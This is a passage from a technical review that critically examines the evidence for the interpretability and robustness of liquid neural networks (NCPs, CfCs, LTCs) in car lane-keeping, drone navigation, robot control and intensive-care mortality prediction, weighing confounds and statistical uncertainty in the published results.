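| CfC | 0.139 | 5.50 | 3.00 |
| Fully connected, no memory | 0.135 | 4.88 | 2.88 |

The NCP's information gap was twice that of the next-highest network. It also had the largest gap in the running task, at 0.216 compared with 0.188 for the ODE-RNN, and needed the fewest paths and new concepts there. These results are the best quantitative support for the claim that NCPs are easier to interpret than other small networks.

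The CfC did badly. In the driving task, it came last on five of the paper's six measures and second to last on the information gap. In the running task, its explanations were the longest and introduced the most new concepts. Wang and colleagues analysed only the NCP's command neurons but the CfC's whole recurrent state, so the NCP's advantage may come from its layered wiring. Even so, an engineer cannot assume that a CfC is as interpretable as an NCP. These results come partly from the CfC's own developers.

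No people took part in the study. Wang and colleagues instead rely on earlier work by Isaac Lage and colleagues, who found that readers responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were longer or introduced more new concepts. In the driving task, the information gap agreed fairly well with these indirect signs of readability, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. With only six networks to rank, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.77 about one time in twenty.

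The trees have limits too. They describe one moment at a time, though these networks have memory, and the trees can use only the quantities that the researchers chose. If a neuron responds to roadside bushes but the chosen quantities are only the car's position and heading, the tree will describe the neuron in those terms. The description may still fit well if the bushes usually stand in the same place relative to the car.

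Some individual neurons looked useful to an inspector. In the running task, one NCP neuron followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the animal was about to trip or flip forward. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. In the pendulum task, they found that different neurons covered different parts of the range of movement, both in NCPs and in other networks.

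### From watching neurons to changing them

To establish a neuron's role, a researcher has to change the neuron and see how the output responds. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) takes this approach with much larger driving models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the combined activity of many neurons into features that each tend to represent one concept. It then estimates which features influence the planned route, changes the most promising ones and keeps the few that prove to matter. Hasani's remark that larger models cannot offer insight into their parts was too pessimistic, at least at the level of features.

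In a model of that size, removing neurons one by one and rerunning the whole network each time would take too much computing. In an NCP, it would take little. A researcher could hold each of the 19 neurons at its average value in turn, record how far the steering moves, and then repeat this for all 171 pairs. In the example above, holding h₁ steady would leave n uncancelled and disturb the steering badly, which would reveal the neuron's importance despite its low correlation. The ability to run these tests is probably the most useful thing an inspector gains from a compact network, but the studies by Farsang, Grosu and Wang and their colleagues rely on observing neurons instead.

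There also seems to be no published study in which a person used the maps, plots or trees of a liquid network to find a fault or predict a failure. Researchers could run such a study by planting a fault. They could train some networks on recordings in which a red post stands before every left-hand bend, and others on recordings of the same roads without posts. One group of inspectors would see only videos of the driving, and another would also see the maps and neuron plots. Both groups would predict which networks will miss the bends once the posts are gone.

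## Robust on the road: lane-keeping tests

Engineers can test a steering network without understanding how it works by disturbing its input, letting it drive and counting how often it leaves the road. A network is robust to a disturbance if its performance stays acceptable while the disturbance is present. A network that copes well with a noisy camera may still fail on a snowy road. This definition is useful only if the tester states what the disturbance is, how large it is and what counts as acceptable.

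### Noise, new surroundings and attacks

If a disturbance is random, like electrical noise in a camera, a tester can run repeated laps to estimate how many times a car leaves the road per lap on average. An attacker would choose the disturbance that does the most damage, so robustness to attacks depends on the most times the car would leave the road in one lap under any disturbance the attacker could produce. That maximum can be high even when the average is close to zero.

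Suppose a network steers by the average brightness of an image with 15,600 pixels. Random changes of about 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), mostly cancel out and typically move the average by 0.0024. An attacker who brightens every pixel by 0.3 moves the average by 0.3, or 125 times as far.

Snow, low sun and unfamiliar roads are harder to describe mathematically than random noise. They change many neighbouring pixels together, so their effects don't cancel when averaged. A filter that averages a patch of 5 by 5 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifth of its size, but a shadow covering the whole patch passes through at full strength. Good driving under random noise is therefore weak evidence of good driving in new surroundings. A better test would train a network only on summer recordings and have it drive in winter.

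### The Prius test of 2020

The best-known evidence that liquid networks are robust is the car test in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020), the dissertation behind that paper, describes the test in detail. The researchers fitted a Toyota Prius with a camera, motion sensors and computer-controlled steering, and recorded about 94 minutes of driving on a private road system. They trained the networks on three quarters of the recordings and used the rest to decide when to stop training.

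The networks that steered the Prius were trained on the track where they were tested, so the test provides no evidence about unfamiliar roads. Hasani nevertheless concludes that NCPs can control a vehicle in "previously unseen environments". IST Austria's announcement describes training on many hours of driving in the Boston area, but those recordings were used for a separate open-loop comparison.

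The networks predicted the curvature of the car's path, not the angle of the steering wheel. The researchers calculated the curvature y from the car's rate of turning γ and its speed v:

y = γ/v

A computer then converted each prediction into a steering-wheel angle:

α = K·arctan(L·y)

K is the ratio of the steering wheel angle to the tyre angle, and L is the length of the vehicle. Curvature is a better learning target than steering angle because it describes the path the human driver took, while the steering angle needed to follow a given path also depends on speed, tyre slip, the road surface and the weather.

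The tests compared the 19-neuron NCP, a 64-neuron LSTM, a purely convolutional network and a 64-neuron CT-RNN, the older kind of continuous-time network. On each lap, the car accelerated to a steady 4.47 metres a second, about 16 km/h, and the network took over the steering. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash.

Each network drove five laps with clean images and two laps at each of three noise levels, though a figure caption in the dissertation gives three laps per level. The noise had variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so it typically changed a pixel's brightness by the square root of those values, or 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55. Even the lowest level is much noisier than a working camera's images in daylight.

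Hasani shows the crashes in a bar chart without exact counts, and describes the NCP as significantly more resilient than the other networks as the noise increased. In IST Austria's announcement, Lechner calls the noise "an insurmountable problem for other deep neural networks". That claim goes further than the dissertation's examples. At the highest noise level, the NCP and the CT-RNN both stayed on the road in two places where the LSTM and the convolutional network left it.

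The test also appears to have used one trained copy of each network, so it can't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the networks again. They started the noise generator from the same value for every network, which makes the comparison fairer, but repeated laps may then have shared much of the same noise.

### Why the LSTM did well on recordings and badly on the road

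On the held-out recordings from the track, the LSTM had the lowest error, 3.70. The CT-RNN scored 4.62, the NCP 5.09 and the convolutional network 6.44. A developer choosing a network by these numbers would have picked the LSTM, but it drove badly when the researchers disturbed its input.

Hasani attributes this mainly to memory. Keeping to a lane requires memory of only the last few seconds, but an LSTM can carry information for much longer, so it may learn accidental long-term patterns in the recordings. In an NCP, the training signal fades as it passes back through time. Hasani considers this an advantage here because it makes the network rely on recent images, though engineers usually treat it as a defect.

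The training procedure casts doubt on this explanation. The recurrent networks trained on sequences of 16 frames, or just over half a second, so the LSTM had little opportunity to learn patterns lasting several seconds.

Training on short sequences could also have let an LSTM's memory drift during a drive to values that it never reached in training. A minute of driving is 1,800 frames, more than 100 times the length of a training sequence. To prevent such drift, the researchers restricted the states of the LSTM and the CT-RNN to between −5 and 5. An LTC's state stays within fixed bounds without such a restriction. Resetting the LSTM's memory every 16 frames during a drive would be a simple way to test whether drift impaired its driving.

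Hasani also points to feedback, arguing that networks with memory are especially vulnerable to it because they rely on earlier observations. That may be true, but the NCP also has memory.

The comparison also changed both noise and feedback at once. The recordings were clean and unaffected by the network's commands, while the LSTM's reported failures came in closed-loop driving with noise. Adding the same noise to the recordings would separate the two effects. If the LSTM's error then rose sharply, its sensitivity to noise alone could explain many of the crashes.

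Finally, the researchers trained the networks at different learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the parameters. They used 0.0005 for the LSTM, the CT-RNN and the convolutional network. For the NCP, they used 0.001 in the controller and 0.000025 in the convolutional head, having found that this worked better. The NCP's head, which is the first part of the system to receive the noise, therefore had a learning rate 20 times lower than the LSTM's. An LSTM with an equally low learning rate in its head might have driven better.

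Hasani lists 55 rounds of training for the NCP and 12 for the LSTM. But the LSTM's training error and number of rounds are identical to the convolutional network's, which may be a copying mistake. The researchers acknowledge in the published paper that they did not search exhaustively for the best settings because of the computation required.

### The Lexus test of 2022

Hasani and colleagues tested the CfC in 2022 on a Lexus driving nearly twice as fast as the Prius. They compared several versions of the CfC with an NCP, an LSTM and a purely convolutional network on one kilometre of private road, with and without noise. Whenever the car left its lane, a safety driver intervened and restarted the network from the centre of the road where it had left the lane.

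Every network completed the task, which is evidence that a CfC can keep a car in its lane at 30 km/h but not a reason to prefer one to an LSTM. The reported difference was in the saliency maps, which stayed more consistent under noise for the CfC and the NCP than for the LSTM and the convolutional network.

Hasani and colleagues conclude that the experiment "empirically validates" that CfCs are about as robust as LTC-based networks. The maps alone can't show this because they leave out the controller. The number of interventions at each noise level would be much better evidence. Completing the road is also a coarse measure when a restarted network can still reach the end.

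| | Prius, 2020 | Lexus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time networks | NCP and CT-RNN | CfC versions and NCP |
| Speed | 16 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Recordings | 94 minutes on the test track | 3 hours on varied rural roads |
| Additions to the training data | Artificial shadows | Views from off course, with corrections |
| Test route | One lap of the track's outer path | 1 km of private road |
| Main reported difference | Crashes under noise | Saliency maps under noise |

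The most interesting difference between the two tests is the LSTM's improved performance. Better training may explain part of the improvement, since the 2022 networks had examples of how to recover from mistakes. But the car, road and speed also changed, so the two tests can't show whether training made a difference. Hasani and colleagues do not specify whether "all trained networks" completed the road with noise or only without it.

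### Is it the neuron or the wiring?

In 2020, Lechner called the NCP's resistance to noise "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture". The Prius test could not separate the effects of the two, because the NCP was the only network with either liquid neurons or the four-layer wiring. In 2024, Farsang and colleagues varied the neural model and the wiring separately in a comparison that also included closed-loop drives in the VISTA simulator.

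The title *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* refers to two ways nerve cells connect. At an electrical synapse, current flows directly between cells, and the receiving cell's voltage follows that of the sending cell. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases chemicals that open channels in the receiving cell. Farsang and colleagues show that simplified equations for electrical synapses lead to the CT-RNN, and those for chemical synapses lead to the LTC.

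They trained the networks on human driving in summer and winter, with random changes to brightness, contrast and colour. The training data also included views of the car pointing off course, from which the network had to recover. Each kind of network then made 125 simulated drives per season at each noise level. None had trained with this noise. The table gives the error on recordings and the percentage of drives that ended in a crash:

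| Network | Error on recordings | Summer, variance 0.1 | Winter, variance 0.1 | Summer, variance 0.2 | Winter, variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, 19 neurons, NCP wiring | 0.173 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| LTC, 19 neurons, fully connected | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 2% |
| CT-RNN, 19 neurons, NCP wiring | 0.174 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons, NCP wiring | 0.163 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
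| CT-RNN, 64 neurons, fully connected | 0.219 | 9% | 6% | 68% | 25% |

Without noise, only the fully connected CT-RNN crashed, in 2% of the winter drives. No crashes in 125 drives is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 2.4% at the 95% confidence level.

The wiring has the largest effect, as the summer results for the two 64-neuron CT-RNNs under heavy noise show. NCP wiring also cut the parameters from 8,320 to 1,828, so some of the benefit may come from the smaller network. For LTC neurons, NCP wiring reduced crashes from 18% to 11%, but that difference could be due to chance.

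The benefit of liquid neurons depends on whether the networks compared have the same number of neurons or the same number of parameters. With 19 neurons in NCP wiring, the LTC crashed less often than the CT-RNN in both seasons, but it had almost four times as many parameters. The larger CT-RNN in NCP wiring, which has almost exactly as many parameters as the LTC, crashed less often than the LTC in summer and slightly more often in winter, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Farsang and colleagues conclude that both the wiring and the type of synapse matter, though their crash figures support the conclusion about wiring more strongly.

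In the Prius test, the NCP's advantage over the CT-RNN and the LSTM may have come largely from its wiring. The CT-RNN had 64 fully connected neurons, the weakest design in the simulator, and the LSTM was also fully connected.

A sparse LSTM would have been a useful addition. In the open-loop test on the Boston recordings, Hasani also tried an LSTM trained to have 95% of its connections missing. Its error was 3.25, hardly worse than the full LSTM's 3.17. But only the full LSTM drove the Prius, and the 2024 study included no LSTM.

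The value of the wiring seems to depend on the training too. In the Boston test, LTC networks with random or full connections had errors of about 5.2, compared with 3.22 for the NCP. Their average errors on the training data were also much higher, at 2.12 and 2.41 against 0.43. These errors varied widely between training runs, and some runs had probably gone wrong. In 2024, under a different training procedure, the fully connected LTC came much closer to the NCP.

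### When recordings predict driving

The results of the two studies differ on how far a developer can rely on recorded data. In the Prius test, the network with the lowest error on recordings drove badly under noise. In the simulator, the CT-RNN with the lowest error crashed least in summer under heavy noise, and the one with the highest error crashed most. Across the five networks, the rank correlation between error on recordings and summer crashes is 0.9.

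The correlation with winter crashes is only 0.5. Farsang and colleagues calculated a second error that gives more weight to sharper bends. It correlates at 0.9 with winter crashes but only 0.6 with summer crashes. These figures are rough because they come from five networks. They suggest that testing on recordings can identify a very poor network but is less reliable for choosing among good ones.

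Lechner and colleagues studied the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in *Are all vision models created equal?* (2022), which also supplied the driving recordings for the 2024 study. The simulator results make it plausible that the gap depends on the training as well as the network. All five networks had learned to recover from off-course positions, and four of them drove without crashing until the noise reached its heaviest level.

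Lane-keeping tests need to count crashes as well as measure how smoothly a network steers. Farsang and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest change in a network's predicted curvature from one moment to the next. On clean summer images, the fully connected LTC and CT-RNN were equally smooth, both averaging 0.0076. But under moderate noise in summer, the LTC never crashed, while the CT-RNN crashed in 9% of drives.

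Farsang and colleagues used the VISTA simulator partly because earlier comparisons of networks in it had agreed with tests on real roads. But every network had trained on both summer and winter drives, so the tests in those seasons do not show how the networks would handle a season they had not seen. The same is true of Farsang and Grosu's 2026 comparison. Random pixel noise was the only disturbance that the 2024 study deliberately kept out of training.

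### How much of driving this covers

Keeping to a lane is a small part of driving. The networks in both cars controlled only the steering, at a constant speed on private roads, and didn't have to change lanes or give way. Hasani also removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from the recordings for the open-loop test on public roads around Boston, because those situations were ambiguous.

The 2020 paper's abstract describes the NCP as a controller for "task-specific parts of a complex autonomous system", a narrower claim than having built a self-driving car. A complete system would also need to detect other road users and plan around them. The NCP's results don't show how well it would work with the rest of such a system.

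Robustness could weaken at higher speeds. A recurrent network can reduce random noise by combining several images, but this delays its response. If a controller blends 10% of each new estimate of the road with 90% of its previous one, random noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size, but the estimate lags about 0.3 seconds behind the road. In that time the car travels 1.3 metres at 16 km/h, 2.5 metres at 30 km/h and more than 8 metres at 100 km/h. A network that relies on such averaging could pass the Prius test and still turn too late into a bend on a fast road.

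## Robust in drones and other robots

The lane-keeping tests mostly used roads and seasons like those in the training data. *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test on a real drone. Networks trained to fly to an object in a wood had to reach it on a city campus.

### Flying to a red camping chair

The drone was a DJI M300, a commercial quadcopter with a forward-facing camera and a small onboard computer. Each network received only the camera images, and its outputs set the drone's velocity and rate of turn. A human pilot recorded the training data by flying the drone between five targets in the wood. The recordings cover summer, autumn and winter, so the later flights tested the networks in new places more than in new seasons. The researchers cut the recordings into single approaches to a target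 and gave each network a final round of training on approaches to a red camping chair.

They also made artificial flights from still images. They took a picture with the chair near one edge, cropped smaller and smaller windows from it, and enlarged each to full size, so that the chair seemed to move to the centre and grow. Like the off-course views in the Lexus training data, these sequences contained examples of how to correct an error.

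In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from the chair, with the chair in view. A flight succeeded if the drone settled within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. It failed if the chair left the picture for good or the drone took more than 30 seconds to arrive. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places. "Training Woods" was the original spot and "Alternative Woods" was another spot nearby. "Urban Lawn" was a campus lawn among buildings and reflective metal, and "Urban Patio" was a brick terrace with several other chairs, some also red.

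| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE, a GRU combined with a neural ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN, a convolutional network over time | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In both parts of the wood, the CfC beat the LSTM by a single flight. On the patio, it succeeded in 27 flights and the LSTM in 11, a difference of 40 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

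√(0.675·0.325/40 + 0.275·0.725/40) ≈ 0.102

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 60 points. Luck in the flights is therefore an unlikely explanation for the CfC's lead, although its size is uncertain. The same calculation gives 10 to 45 points on the lawn.

The NCP's results are less clear. It led the LSTM by 25 points on the patio, with an interval of about 4 to 46, but had two fewer successes on the lawn. Chahine and colleagues write in their abstract that this level of robustness is exclusive to liquid networks, in both their differential-equation and closed forms. The table supports that for the CfC but not consistently for the NCP. The ODE-RNN and the GRU-ODE also have continuous-time states but did worse than the LSTM everywhere, so a continuous-time state is not enough to make a network robust.

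The researchers searched automatically for good training settings for every architecture, which makes the comparison fairer than the Prius test. But they flew only one trained copy of each network, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between flights but not between training runs. The CfC also had the NCP's sparse four-layer wiring, which could explain part of its lead, since wiring made the largest difference in the 2024 driving simulations by Farsang and colleagues.

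### Farther away, rotated and half hidden

Ten flights per network from each of three distances gave the most lopsided result. From 10 metres, the LSTM, the NCP and the CfC all succeeded every time. From 20 metres, with the chair in shade, the CfC succeeded nine times, the NCP five times, the ODE-RNN once and the LSTM never. From 30 metres, the CfC managed two flights, the NCP one and the others none, which is too few to separate them. (The published 5% for the TCN at 10 metres is impossible with ten flights.)

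Turning the chair on the lawn or covering half of it with a black curtain changes the target without changing the rest of the scene. This comes closer to testing what the network responds to than moving to a new location, where everything changes at once. Rotating the chair by 90° or 180° halved the LSTM's success rate, while the CfC's stayed above 80%. The NCP lost about 40% of its successes at 90°, which brought its success rate close to the LSTM's, but almost none at 180°. With the chair half covered, the LSTM lost 60% of its successes and the CfC about 30%. The NCP lost none, so the two liquid networks had nearly equal success rates.

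In a longer test, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn, with a blue bin, a yellow chair and two other red chairs as decoys. The CfC completed 14 of 20 runs (70%) and the LSTM completed 30%. A separate program decided when the drone should move on to the next chair. It computed a saliency map during the flight and, once a bright patch in the map was large enough, took control and made the drone climb 1.6 metres so that the old chair was out of view. A network whose convolutional head gave unclear maps could therefore fail this test even if it flew well. The weather during the test is uncertain, since the description mentions both extremely bright sunlight and a cloudy day.

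The networks also had to follow a chair as people moved it between checkpoints 5 metres apart. In flights where the network began to follow, the CfC reached an average of 8.8 checkpoints and the LSTM 5.8. On a sports field with glare and strong wind, the liquid networks followed only slightly farther than the LSTM, though the CfC began to follow more than twice as often.

### Seeing the chair and flying elsewhere

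Chahine and colleagues attribute these results to causal understanding, citing the 2021 argument and simulated drone experiments by Vorbach and colleagues. But success is hard to explain from Chahine and colleagues' saliency maps alone. In some failed flights, the LSTM's map correctly highlighted the chair, but the drone still flew away from it or towards a decoy. The fault must then lie in how the controller used the features, which the maps don't show.

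An inspector would have to look at the controller's own neurons. Tylkin, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for flight control in *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*. They trained NCPs to reach goals and avoid moving obstacles, and because the networks had few neurons, they could interpret the learned controllers cell by cell. Examining single cells is a sensible way to look for a fault like the LSTM's, though confirming one would again require changing neurons as well as observing them.

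### From a simulated room to a real drone

Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, who was not involved in the 2023 study, called its results remarkable in MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, but said their importance depended on confirmation in other experiments. Some of the later evidence comes from the same laboratory. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained networks entirely in simulation and flew them on the same model of drone as in the 2023 study.

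The researchers took 430 photographs of a room with a phone and built a three-dimensional model from which a computer could render new views. In this simulated room, they trained the networks to imitate a control program that steered towards a coloured sphere and then turned left if the sphere was red or right if it was blue. The real-world tests took place in the same room, with cardboard discs instead of spheres.

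The main CfC trained on images that arrived at random intervals, at rates between 1 and 10 a second. Two other CfCs trained at steady rates of 3 and 9 images a second, and the LSTM trained at 3. Each network made 40 real flights. The main CfC succeeded in 30, the other two CfCs in 22 each, and the LSTM in 5. On a campus lawn, the main CfC succeeded in 20 of 40 flights and the LSTM in none.

The fairest of these comparisons is between the LSTM and the CfC trained at the same steady rate. The CfC's 42.5-point lead has a 95% interval of about 24 to 61 points, so chance variation between flights is unlikely to explain it. In the simulated room, the two had been much closer, with 79% and 72% success at the first target. But the LSTM had just over 300,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as the CfC, and a smaller LSTM might have transferred better. Chance in training may also matter. In the real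 room, the 3-a-second CfC succeeded with 85% of the blue targets but only 25% of the red ones.

The experiment also shows that including elapsed time in the formula does not guarantee that a network will work at a new frame rate. On a long simulated course, with all networks running at 3 images a second, the CfC trained at that rate passed an average of 83.4 targets, and the one trained on random intervals passed 56.1. The CfC trained at 9 images a second passed only 2.3, hardly more than the LSTM's 1.4. When a CfC is trained at a steady rate, the elapsed time in its gate never changes, so the training data has no examples of how the gate should respond to a different interval.

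### When the timing goes wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, studied timing directly. Their group in Shenzhen is independent of the MIT team. The drone had to avoid obstacles using a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and the networks learned by trial in a simulator instead of by imitation. LNN-Fly is a relative of the CfC with the update

new h = α·h + (1 − α)·[ω/(ω + λ)]·κ, where α = e^(−(ω + λ)Δt)

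Here h is the network's state, κ the value it moves towards, ω the speed of that movement, λ a rate of forgetting that depends on the sensor readings, and Δt the time since the last update. The researchers trained the network with varying intervals between commands, at a rate of around 30 commands a second. They then slowed the network down in a second simulator that runs the drone's real flight software.

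To find out whether the elapsed time mattered, they tested a version that always assumed a thirtieth of a second had passed. The table gives successes in 20 flights. In the last two rows, the rate switched every two seconds and the LiDAR updated only at every third command.

| Commands a second | LNN-Fly | LNN-Fly, fixed interval | CfC | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
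| 8 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 10 | failed |
| 30 and 8 in turn | 17 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| 30 and 5 in turn | 14 | 7 | 14 | failed |

At the training rate and at a third of it, the LSTM succeeded as often as the others. The liquid networks did better when the timing got much worse, but most of their advantage depended on being given the true interval. At 8 commands a second, LNN-Fly without that information was no better than the LSTM. This is the clearest evidence from a robot that explicit elapsed time helps a controller. With 20 flights per condition, the individual differences are uncertain, but nearly all are in the same direction. The plain CfC did about as well as LNN-Fly, so the new forgetting mechanism added little to LNN-Fly's tolerance of bad timing.

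Elapsed time does not explain every difference. When the command rate stayed at 30 a second but the LiDAR updated only at every fifth command, the LSTM fell to 11 successes, while the fixed-interval LNN-Fly had 19. The comparison also seems to have omitted an obvious baseline, an LSTM that receives the interval as an extra input.

On a real drone, LNN-Fly made 20 flights along a narrow corridor at 2 metres a second without a collision, at both 10 and 30 commands a second. Twenty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The flights show that the system works, but they don't show that it needs a liquid network, because no LSTM was flown on the hardware. Huang and colleagues report that success falls at high speed and drops substantially when obstacles move fast. Training penalised the drone for flying close to obstacles, but the system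 has no mechanism, such as a control barrier function, to enforce a minimum distance in flight.

Running time onboard varied widely even though the number of operations was fixed. The network took about 2.5 milliseconds to compute a typical command, but one command in twenty took more than 27 of the 33 milliseconds available at the faster rate, mainly because other software was competing for the computer.

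Other kinds of memory can also tolerate poor timing. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes an LSTM that controls a cheap four-legged robot. With up to 320 milliseconds of extra delay in its joint measurements, the LSTM kept the same rhythm of 5.3 strides a second, while the movements commanded by a network without memory shrank. This was an open-loop test, and a controller that ignored its sensors would also keep its rhythm, so the result doesn't show that the LSTM could control a real robot safely with such delays.

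### Predicting a robot's motion

In the 2022 CfC paper, networks were tested on predicting the next state of a simulated walker, Walker2D. The CfC narrowly beat the LTC and had a clearly lower squared error than a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models (0.643 against 0.761). None of these networks moved the walker, so the results don't show how well they would control a robot.

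Estimation is a similar case. In *Temporal Learning for End-Effector Position Estimation under Aerodynamic Disturbances* (2026), a GRU, a CfC and other models estimate the position of the tip of a drone's flexible arm, but they do not steer it.

A prediction affects a robot's safety once a controller acts on it. *Liquid-Augmented MPC in Quadrupedal Robot for Disturbance Learning* (2025) uses a liquid network in this way, to learn disturbances inside the controller of a four-legged robot. Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan (2026), in *LiquidMPPI*, did the same with a Crazyflie, a drone small enough to fly indoors, and compared four kinds of network as predictors. At each moment their controller:

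1. makes thousands of random variations on its current plan, each ten commands long;
2. uses the network to predict where each variation would take the drone;
3. scores each prediction by its distance from the desired path and the effort it needs;
4. averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with low costs;
5. carries out the first command, measures the drone's new position and starts again.

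Lower prediction error did not always lead to better control. With 64 units, the LSTM had the lowest average prediction errors on routine paths, yet it tracked worst of the four in the simplest simulator. The controller needs only short forecasts and corrects them with every new measurement, while the prediction test let errors build up over 1,000 steps.

The hardest simulated task was a fast, weaving path. The table shows how far successful flights typically strayed from the path and, in brackets, how many flights out of 100 failed.

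| Units | LSTM | Neural ODE | CfC | LTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.819 m (99) | 0.204 m (0) | 0.185 m (0) | 0.189 m (0) |
| 32 | 0.200 m (0) | 0.169 m (0) | 0.185 m (0) | 0.197 m (1) |
| 64 | 0.401 m (5) | 0.188 m (1) | 0.191 m (1) | 0.206 m (1) |

Among the smallest networks, the liquid ones clearly outperformed the LSTM. At 32 units, the LSTM flew without a failure and the neural ODE was the most accurate, though the larger networks also had ten times as much initial training data. The CfC was the most consistent across sizes. Its advantage cannot come from tracking elapsed time, because Nazarians and colleagues held the interval in its formula constant.

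Controller settings also affected the results. The 64-unit neural ODE completed 99 of 100 weaving flights, but under the settings for routine paths it completed only 20 of 500. Each entry in the table comes from a single trained network.

A simple physics model used in place of the networks beat all of them on the weaving path, with no failures and an error of 0.167 metres. The same model had generated all the training data, so the networks were learning to imitate it. An engineer who already has such a model would need another reason to replace it, such as faster computation, but the researchers leave comparisons using equal amounts of computation to future work.

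Nazarians and colleagues flew only the eight-unit CfC and LSTM on the real Crazyflie. The CfC completed all five routine paths, while the LSTM tracked only one successfully. Both finished the weaving path, with errors of 0.207 metres for the CfC and 0.256 metres for the LSTM. Nazarians and colleagues present these flights as demonstrations that do not establish statistical reliability. The simulations suggest that a larger LSTM would have performed better.

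## Accurate on medical time series: prediction without control

Hospital records contain measurements taken at irregular intervals, so they should suit continuous-time networks much better than data from cameras and most robot sensors, which arrives fairly regularly. But a network that predicts deaths from stored records has no influence on the patients, so its mistakes can't build up as they do in a car or a drone.

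### Irregular times and missing values

Researchers often use records from the PhysioNet Challenge of 2012, which cover the first 48 hours of intensive care for 8,000 patients. The records include up to 37 kinds of measurement, such as blood pressure and blood oxygen. Each kind is taken on its own schedule, and most patients' records lack some kinds entirely.

Researchers usually combined the measurements hour by hour. Rubanova and colleagues point out that this leaves only a twentieth of them to train a network on. They instead rounded times to the nearest minute, which kept about half of the measurements and allowed 2,880 time points per patient rather than 48.

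Most values in a medical time series are missing at any given minute. *MTLiquid* states that irregular gaps need no special handling in a CfC. But the CfC's gate takes a single elapsed time, while each measurement has its own. If a nurse took a patient's blood pressure five minutes ago and the laboratory last measured lactate nine hours ago, the gate receives only the five minutes. An engineer has to tell the network separately which values are new and how old the others are.

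### Predicting deaths

In the CfC paper's one test on hospital data, networks predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Hasani and colleagues describe it as predicting the mortality of 8,000 patients, but Shukla and Marlin (2021), in *Multi-Time Attention Networks for Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, report that only 4,000 of the records are labelled with the outcome. Of those patients, 13.8% died. A program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 86% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure for this test.

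Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The network gives each patient a risk score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of deaths detected against the share of survivors wrongly flagged at every possible risk-score threshold.

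An AUC of 0.84 still allows many false alarms. If the scores of patients who die and patients who survive follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that detects 80% of deaths also flags about 29% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients, it would give 110 correct warnings and about 250 false ones.

The table combines the main results in the preprint of the CfC paper with those of two attention networks that Shukla and Marlin developed:

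| Network | AUC | Training time, minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-time attention, full version | 0.858 | 0.2 |
| Multi-time attention, encoder only | 0.854 | 0.1 |
| CfC-noGate | 0.840 | 0.1 |
| CfC | 0.839 | 0.1 |
| PhasedLSTM | 0.836 | 0.3 |
| CfC-mmRNN | 0.834 | 0.2 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.833 | 16.5 |
| Latent ODE | 0.829 | 22.0 |
| GRU-D | 0.818 | 0.7 |
| GRU with gap lengths as inputs | 0.787 | 0.5 |
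| LTC | 0.648 | 0.5 |
| Cf-S | 0.643 | 0.1 |

The best CfC variant beats the PhasedLSTM by 0.004 in AUC. The test set is a fifth of the labelled records, or 800 patients, of whom about 110 died. In a group of that size, an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.024. The comparison is more precise than this because the networks were tested on the same patients, but a lead of 0.004 could still easily be luck. Hasani and colleagues claim only that CfCs "perform competitively", which is fair.

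Shukla and Marlin's networks do not use a differential equation. They estimate each measurement at 128 fixed times by averaging the observed values:

estimate at time t = Σᵢ weight(t, tᵢ)·xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value observed at time tᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on the times, in a way that the network learns from the data. A gated recurrent network then processes the estimates in order.

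Hasani and colleagues took the scores of two other networks from Shukla and Marlin's table but left out the table's two attention networks, which scored highest. In their caption, they say they excluded attention-based models because the experiment involved no pretraining (earlier training on other data). Shukla and Marlin don't mention pretraining either, so this reason doesn't seem to apply to their attention networks.

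The ranking also depends on the data. Shukla and Marlin used 53,211 records from MIMIC-III, a larger set. The ODE-RNN and the latent ODE both scored 0.856 on these records and the full attention network scored 0.854, but Shukla and Marlin did not find the difference statistically significant.

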